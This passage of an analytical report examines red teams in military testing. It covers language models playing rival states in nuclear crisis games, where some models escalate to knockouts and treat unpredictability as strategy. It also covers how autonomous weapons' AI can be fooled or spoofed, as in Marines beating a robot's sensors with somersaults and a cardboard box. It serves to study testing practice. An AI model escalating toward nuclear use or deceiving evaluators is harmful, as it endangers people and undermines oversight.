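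The "personalities" that Payne describes may come partly from the game's briefings. He calls Gemini "The Madman", in part because it wrote about its unpredictability as a tool. But the briefing for one of the two countries described its leader as unpredictable, and Gemini was playing that country in at least some of the games he quotes. Claude wrote similar things when it played the same leader. The briefing can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 never treated unpredictability as a strategy, while Gemini did so on 29 per cent of its turns. Payne's game does not separate the effect of the assigned role from any habits of the models' own.

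### Playing a particular foreign leader

The CIA spent two years developing a chatbot that now lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to a New York Times report carried in The Star as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). A language model's training data includes far more Soviet speeches than the former Communists in the mock Kremlin that Kent ridiculed had read, but it also includes Western books interpreting those speeches. The danger is that the model will imitate Khrushchev as those books portray him rather than as he was.

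The best evidence on whether a language model can stay in character as another person comes from simulations of politicians whose real decisions are on record. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), researchers told models to vote as individual members of the parliament. The models' own centre-left leaning affected both how they predicted votes and how well they kept to a member's position when given invented debates. They did better when they had more information about a politician and could reason in open text before answering. This is encouraging for simulating leaders with a long public record, but much less help with secretive ones.

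Other researchers have replayed the Cuban Missile Crisis. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), models playing the two governments reached de-escalation on 93 per cent of paths through the game. *From Script to Stage* (2025) scored a similar replay by how closely the American and Soviet agents' actions resembled those of the historical leaders and whether the crisis ended the same way.

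We can't tell from these replays whether a model is reasoning or recalling what happened. Every large model was trained on accounts of how the crisis ended, probably many thousands of them. If asked to write the intelligence estimate of 19 September 1962, a model would very likely predict the missiles, but that wouldn't show whether it reasoned about Khrushchev better than Kent's analysts did. Payne's models played invented states, so they had no known ending to repeat, and they never backed down. The difference may come from the rules of the two games as well as from memory, but it is a good reason not to trust a replay of a famous event.

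Even a model's instructions can encourage mirror-imaging. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) prompts each model to act as an experienced analyst at a big think tank and make three decisions per round for each of five governments, so one imaginary analyst decides what all five want. A game designer who let one American play five countries would expect the countries' policies to resemble each other.

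*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) makes a broader comparison. It puts eight models into six roles in a dispute over Greenland and compares their actions with how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. It also estimates each model's preferences in each role and across all roles. Records of real crises are a better standard than another model's opinion. But a model could match the average government in those records and still be a poor imitation of a particular leader, and intelligence agencies usually want to know about particular leaders.

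A fairer but more difficult test would use decisions absent from a model's training data. Researchers could take a crisis whose documents a government released after the model's training ended, give the model only what was known at the time, and compare its reasons with the leader's private ones. They could also rename and rearrange an old crisis until the model no longer recognised it, though this would remove details that the real leader cared about. The private reasons matter more than the action, since a model might keep missiles out of Cuba because it predicts that Moscow would be cautious, or put them in because its training data described the photographs.

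### Cheap games and varied opponents

The main argument for using language models as players is that they make it practical to repeat a game many times. Lamparth and colleagues needed 214 experts to fill 48 teams, but they could run 80 simulated games for each set-up and then change the set-up. They suggest that governments could use the models to test more scenarios, forms of deterrence and ways to avoid accidental escalation than human games would allow.

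Repeating a game many times makes rare events easier to detect. If a dangerous action happens in 2 per cent of games, the chance of seeing it at least once is 62 per cent in 48 games (1 − 0.98⁴⁸) and nearly 100 per cent in 500. A human war game played once would probably miss it. Repetition would also show that a result like the nine hits in the Midway games was unusual.

Playing 500 games with one model samples the same player 500 times. The games show how often that model does something, but they can't correct an error it makes every time. In Payne's self-play games, Claude against Claude reached a knockout in 7 turns and Gemini against Gemini ended in 9, while GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 lasted the full 40. A planner who used only one of these models would have been confident, and possibly quite wrong, about how quickly such a crisis develops.

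Using several models helps, though perhaps less than expected, because their makers train them on much of the same text and often in similar ways. Asking one model to play several characters may help even less. Models told to play pacifists and sociopaths in 2024 made the same choices, and although Payne's newer models did take on their assigned temperaments, he did not test whether changing the character alone would change the outcome. Before relying on a Red player, organisers can easily test this by running the same game with opposite descriptions of the enemy leader. If the results are the same, the description did not affect the outcome.

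The models are probably most useful for proposing moves for human players to examine. A model could have generated fifty other guerrilla plans for the Quantico lieutenants in a few minutes. People who know the country would still have to judge which plans its leaders might choose. A bad suggestion does little harm in this role, but a model that plays Red alone can give Blue the same inaccurate picture of the enemy in every game.

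## Testing autonomous weapons against an enemy who adapts

When a language model plays Red poorly in a staff exercise, it misleads the staff, but someone may still object. An autonomous weapon acts on its program's assumptions about the enemy in battle. American policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human action.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

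The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and rewrote it in January 2023. The rewritten directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

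The Department of Defense's earlier wording was that these measures "will ensure" it, and did not mention countermeasures. Paul Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, calls the new wording a softer requirement. The new verb is softer, but no test can ensure how a weapon will perform against a countermeasure that nobody has thought of yet. The added clause also gives testers a clearer duty, although "practicable" leaves someone on Blue's side to decide what the enemy could do.

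Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, verify that there are plans for realistic tests that include possible enemy actions. Before the weapon goes into service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official, and the three verify that the tests assessed the weapon's performance under those conditions. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive both reviews for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from the reviews, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden missile or drone attacks, but the testing rules still apply to them.

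The Pentagon's chief weapons tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether the weapons the office oversees have met them. The office has a seat on the working group that advises the approving officials, but the director is not one of those officials.

The directive does not define an adaptive adversary or set a minimum number of trials or a pass mark. It requires a new review when a modified weapon is expected to face substantially different countermeasures from those already considered. If an enemy changes his methods while Blue's weapon stays the same, the directive relies on monitoring to show when a change in the weapon's surroundings calls for more tests.

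These rules may already be out of date. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one. Outsiders also know little about how officials apply it. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about the review process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

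### Finding an enemy to test against

Testers can sometimes buy or capture an enemy's tank. It is much harder to get hold of his current software and the people who decide how to use it, and testers may have only wreckage to study.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, which found that human operators directed the drone towards the station and that its software then selected the target. Investigators recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, and software that appeared to use visual recognition. They think the target was the station's propane tanks.

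A tester could now build a stand-in around the same computer. It might reproduce what that drone did in July, but not the changes its makers made in August or how its operators would respond if Blue began covering its fuel tanks. The stand-in would be an evidentiary threat in Sandoz's sense, based on what intelligence has already documented.

The easiest substitute for the enemy is a copy of Blue's own weapon, which is available and familiar to testers. It will reveal any fault that appears whenever two such weapons meet, such as collisions or attacks on each other. But using it to model the enemy builds mirror-imaging into the test, because it has Blue's sensors, limits on risk and criteria for firing. It can also share a blind spot with its opponent, as KataGo can in self-play.

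The problem is worse when both sides' machines react to each other. Suppose two navies patrol a strait with unmanned boats, and Blue's software sends nine boats for every ten of Red's that it detects. When Blue tests the software against a copy of itself, every confrontation dies down, because ten boats draw nine, nine draw about eight, and after ten full exchanges, in which each side responds once, only about one is left. But the real Red's software sends 13 boats for every ten it detects. Each full exchange then increases the numbers by 17 per cent (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17), so ten boats become 48 after ten exchanges. The confrontation grows whenever the product of the two ratios is more than one, so Blue's designers can't tell whether their own cautious setting is safe without knowing Red's.

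Something similar happened on Amazon in April 2011, when the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers' pricing programs had raised the price of a textbook about flies, *The Making of a Fly*, to more than $23 million. One program set its price slightly below its rival's, and the other set its price about 27 per cent above the first's. If the first seller had tested its program against a copy of itself, the price would have fallen slowly.

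Expectations about the other side's machines can also encourage a military to automate its own. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by NDTV, quotes a warning in American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. If planners elsewhere follow the doctrine's reasoning, each side may automate because it expects the other to. That expectation could well be correct, but planners could not learn from it how the other side's machine behaves.

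Blue's own weapon becomes a better stand-in for the enemy's if both sides build on the same commercial parts or publicly available AI models. Senator Ruben Gallego's (2026) letter about NSPM-11 quotes the memorandum's aim to "adapt commercial or open-source AI technologies". If Blue's target-recognition software began as a public model, the enemy could also practise at home against a similar model, as the Go attackers did against KataGo.

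Gallego also raises the possibility that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system into killing civilians or friendly troops instead of trying to survive it. An allied government could respond to the deaths by restricting American bases or flights. A Red told to avoid getting hit would never try this. Testers would have to tell Red to lure the weapon into attacking a bus, and count each attack on the bus as a failure even if the weapon destroyed every enemy truck. Such a test would be well within the directive, which treats decoys and spoofing (false signals) as causes of failure.

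### Two hundred trials

Suppose an army tests an autonomous anti-vehicle drone 200 times against trucks that drive as the enemy's manual prescribes. The drone destroys the right truck 190 times, or 95 per cent of the time. Because the 200 trials are a sample, the testers calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs from about 91 to 97 per cent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 sets of trials.

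The true rate here is the drone's rate against trucks that follow the manual. Suppose there is also a tactic that Red never tried, such as parking beside burning wrecks, and the drone would succeed against it only 40 per cent of the time. If the enemy uses the tactic in a share *q* of encounters, the overall success rate is

95 × (1 − *q*) + 40 × *q* = 95 − 55*q* per cent.

If the enemy uses the tactic a tenth of the time, the drone succeeds in 89.5 per cent of encounters. If he always uses it, the drone succeeds in 40 per cent. Once he uses it more than about 7 per cent of the time, the real success rate is below the reported interval.

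More trials of the same kind do not help. With 1,900 successes in 2,000, the interval narrows to roughly 94 to 96 per cent, which looks more authoritative but is no closer to 40 per cent, the drone's assumed success rate against the untried tactic. Ten trials against that tactic would be far more useful than the extra 1,800. At a true rate of 40 per cent, the chance of eight or more successes in ten is only about 1 per cent, so the testers would almost certainly notice that something was wrong.

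An enemy who adapts will change *q*, because he has good reason to repeat whatever works. The second drone in the table does worse than the first against an enemy who follows the manual, succeeding in 80 per cent of encounters, but better against the new tactic, succeeding in 75 per cent.

| Share of encounters in which the enemy uses the tactic | First drone | Second drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 80% |
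| 10% | 89.5% | 79.5% |
| 20% | 84% | 79% |
| 40% | 73% | 78% |
| 80% | 51% | 76% |
| 100% | 40% | 75% |

The second drone is the better choice if the enemy uses the tactic more than 30 per cent of the time, but a competition against the doctrinal Red would eliminate it. The Pentagon is about to choose weapons by competition. Owen West and Max Strasiser run Project Agincourt, which is preparing a new command for autonomous warfare. They wrote in October 2026 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat will eventually expose a bad choice, but by then the army may have bought thousands of the wrong drone.

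Monitoring after fielding may not give much warning either. With *q* at a tenth, the first drone would succeed about 18 times in its first 20 attacks. A drone that was really 95 per cent reliable would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time, so an officer watching only the total would have no reason to worry. An officer who saw burning wrecks in the videos of both failures might ask within days whether the wrecks had caused them.

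The example depends on the 40 per cent figure, which is invented. If Red's most effective practicable tactic cut success only to 85 per cent, the doctrinal trials would be a decent guide. Testers can find out which situation they are in only if Red is free to search for such tactics.

### Marines under a cardboard box

The untried tactic can be simple. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre tells a story he heard from Phil Root, a DARPA official. A DARPA team spent six days training a robot's sensors to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, the engineers put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and asked eight Marines to reach it undetected from about 300 metres away.

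All eight succeeded. Two of them somersaulted the whole way. Two more hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly as they approached, and another stripped a fir tree and walked in disguised as a tree. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and its training had not included anyone somersaulting.

The Marines had no access to the software. They had watched the robot for nearly a week, could choose their own methods, and obviously enjoyed winning. In all three respects they were freer than most Reds in this report. They were also young Americans, so the episode is not specific evidence of how Russian or Chinese soldiers would behave, but any army could use a cardboard box as a countermeasure.

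Eight approaches are too few to measure the robot's detection rate precisely. Eight misses in eight independent approaches would rule out a true rate above about 31 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, since 0.69⁸ is about 0.05, but these approaches were not independent. Some Marines worked in pairs, and all of them probably discussed the problem. The account is also second-hand and almost certainly embellished. It is still good evidence that a few days' training on cooperative people can leave a large gap in what a robot detects, but it is a poor guide to current systems, which learn from far more varied data.

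Engineers could have fixed that gap by adding somersaults and boxes to the training data. KataGo's developers similarly trained it against the ring trap, but new attackers then found other ways to beat it. The useful measure is therefore how long a fresh group of Marines takes to find the next trick after each fix. The directive already requires tests that a weapon's AI can be reprogrammed quickly. Testers could time the cycle from Red's discovery of a trick to a corrected weapon that still works against the old tactics, and compare it with how often the enemy changes methods.

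In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Army Ranger platoon leader contrasts the sky, where little can confuse a sensor, with a street full of rubble, burnt-out vehicles and people who may be hanging out washing or preparing to fire. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in the sky but that software can't replace a soldier's judgement on the street. His own evidence fits that conclusion less well than he allows. In Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised an attack after his snipers, his machine-gun team and the radio intercepts all pointed to the same place, and two Rangers were wounded. He concedes that software flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome.

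A fair test would compare a human team, a weapon acting alone, and a human team using the weapon's software as an adviser, all on the same ambiguous street against the same deceptive red team. If each is tested only against a cooperative enemy, the weapon will probably look best, because it is fast and accurate and nobody is trying to fool it.

### Testers with less time than the enemy

The Pentagon's cyber red teams, hackers it employs to attack its own weapons and networks, are the closest thing it has to an adaptive Red in routine testing. They work under tight restrictions. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reviewed their tests of weapons and found that the teams typically had days or weeks with a system, whereas a determined enemy could spend months or years. The teams were also barred from some kinds of attack, including attacks on contractors' networks.

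The teams still got in, and two testers gained access to one weapon system in an hour and full control of it within a day. A win by a limited Red is therefore strong evidence of a weakness, because the limits worked against it and a real attacker would have had more time, but a loss is weak evidence of security because the limits may have caused it. The same reasoning applies to Hedgehog and Millennium Challenge, provided that the rules did not also help Red, as the fault in the 2002 missile simulation did.

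In its annual reports to Congress in the mid-2010s, the Pentagon's test office warned of a shortage of skilled people for certified cyber red teams. Demand for the teams had risen sharply while the military's own cyber forces and private companies were hiring their members away. A team short of experienced people will repeat the attacks it knows, and the weapon's defenders will learn to stop those.

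Then, in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff, supported by about 80 contractors, to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior official). He said an internal review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The smaller office has fewer people to review the services' test plans and question omissions such as a Red force without jammers. This does not necessarily mean fewer trials, because the armed services run most tests themselves.

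Under the 2023 directive, the test office approves operational test plans for major programmes and any others it designates for oversight. A cheap drone may not count as a major programme, and then nobody outside the service has to approve its Red unless the office designates the drone for oversight. New organisations are also taking over much of the testing. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office that coordinates investment in unmanned systems will handle developmental testing, and a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee has proposed a robotics command with its own operational test authority. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon's version, the Autonomous Warfare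 Command, is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

Putting testers and users in one organisation lets the troops who will fly the drone learn its faults early, and gets the results to people who can change it. But the command will exist to field autonomous weapons quickly, so the four questions about independence apply to its Red, especially who picks its members and who may overrule it. Congress created the Pentagon's test office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge weapons they wanted to buy.

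Ordinary rules on radio jamming can limit Red even when no one is trying to protect a weapon. American testers, including those playing Red, need permission to jam because jammers can disrupt phones, aircraft navigation and emergency radio. In a September 2026 memorandum, Hegseth listed access to radio frequencies among four obstacles to getting counter-drone equipment into use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

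In 2022 the US Army chose the X2D, made by the American company Skydio, as its standard small reconnaissance drone. Russian jamming caused it so much trouble in Ukraine that Skydio's chief executive told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that it had not been a very successful platform at the front. The X2D is not an autonomous weapon, but its record shows that a drone the military has officially chosen can do badly once a real enemy interferes.

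Recent trials have included jamming, with mixed success. *The New York Times* reported that in a four-day trial in Alaska in 2025, prototype attack drones missed their targets, one crashed into a mountain, and the soldiers assigned to jam the drones also struggled. Such a trial reveals faults on both sides, but getting past a jammer that soldiers cannot operate properly is little evidence that a drone could withstand Russian jamming. Hedgehog had a better Red in this respect because its Ukrainian crews knew Russian jamming at first hand, but the exercise was not mainly a test of Blue's drones.

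Advocates of speed argue, with good reason, that methods in Ukraine can change within weeks, so a two-year test will measure a weapon against methods the enemy no longer uses. Hegseth's memorandum tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and allows interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. It also requires officials to accept another service's test results for commanders facing the same threat.

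Reusing results makes sense for safety, because a launcher that does not explode when one service uses it probably won't when another does. It is riskier for effectiveness, because a result also depends on the Red the weapon faced, and "the same threat" may mean the same model of drone flown by people with different habits. Gallego fears that the revised directive will compress testing in the same hurry. But a few days against a fresh and inventive Red, repeated every few months, would take less time than a long series of identical trials and would tell commanders more about an enemy who changes.

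### A statement of Red's limits

A test report could describe its Red force as carefully as the weapon. Intelligence specialists already check whether equipment that imitates an enemy's radars and missiles resembles the real thing, but the decisions of the people operating it get much less attention. For the 200 trials above, an honest statement might read as follows.

| Subject | What the report should state | The 200 truck trials |
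|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Which decisions Red made itself | Drivers chose their speed, and the test director chose everything else |
| Knowledge | What Red knew about the weapon | Only that a drone would attack |
| Time | How long Red could practise and change its methods | None, with the same drill in every trial |
| Incentive | What Red gained by winning | Nothing |
| Forbidden actions | What Red could not do, and why | No jamming (flight safety), no smoke or fires (range rules), no civilian vehicles (cost) |

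A reader could quickly see from the last column that the 95 per cent figure applies to trucks making no effort to survive. The column would not list burning wrecks, because nobody had thought of them, but "no smoke or fires" would point to that part of the problem. The entry on incentive matters more than it seems, because Marines who want to embarrass a robot behave differently from contractors paid by the day to drive a truck, even if both have the same permissions.

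The testers' best objection to a free Red is that trials must be repeatable, as it was for the evaluators of the Navy's 2002 experiment. Testers can meet this objection by searching for weaknesses first and measuring them afterward. Red first gets a period of free play in which it tries to beat the weapon by any permitted means, and the testers record what works without calculating a success rate. They then script the most effective trick and repeat it under fixed conditions.

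In the example, the army could use 150 trials for the doctrinal Red, 20 for free search and 30 for repeating whatever Red discovered. If the drone succeeded in 12 of those 30, the interval would run from about 25 to 58 per cent, which is wide but well below 95. Losing 50 trials would widen the doctrinal interval by only about a percentage point. If the 20 free trials turned up nothing, the army would have to report that and how good the searchers were, because an unimaginative Red would also find nothing.

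Testing against an adaptive enemy need not be expensive. Eight Marines found a serious weakness in a day. Costs rise steeply when Red needs realistic jammers, drone swarms or a range remote enough that the interference bothers nobody, and a small programme may not be able to afford these. Its report could still state, at no extra cost, that nobody had tested the weapon against jamming.

Safety justifies some limits on these tests. People can't play targets for an armed weapon, so live trials use unarmed versions or empty vehicles, and much of the deception has to happen in simulation or against sensors alone. But an empty truck does not swerve, and a driver who knows that the drone carries no warhead may take risks that he would avoid in war, or avoid desperate risks that he would take. The test report should state these limits, and the approving officials should not treat the results as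 evidence about behaviour that the safety rules prevented.

Secrecy is harder to answer, because a published list of the tactics Red did not try would tell an enemy where to start. The full statement would have to be classified and go to the officials who approve the weapon, the commanders who will use it, and the congressional committees that oversee the Pentagon. A public version could leave out the tactics but still give the number of trials in which Red chose its own tactics and the number of days it had to prepare. The Pentagon could object that even these figures reveal how thorough its testing was, and for a few sensitive weapons that might be reason enough to withhold them. Commanders would still need the full list of untried tactics, including smoke.
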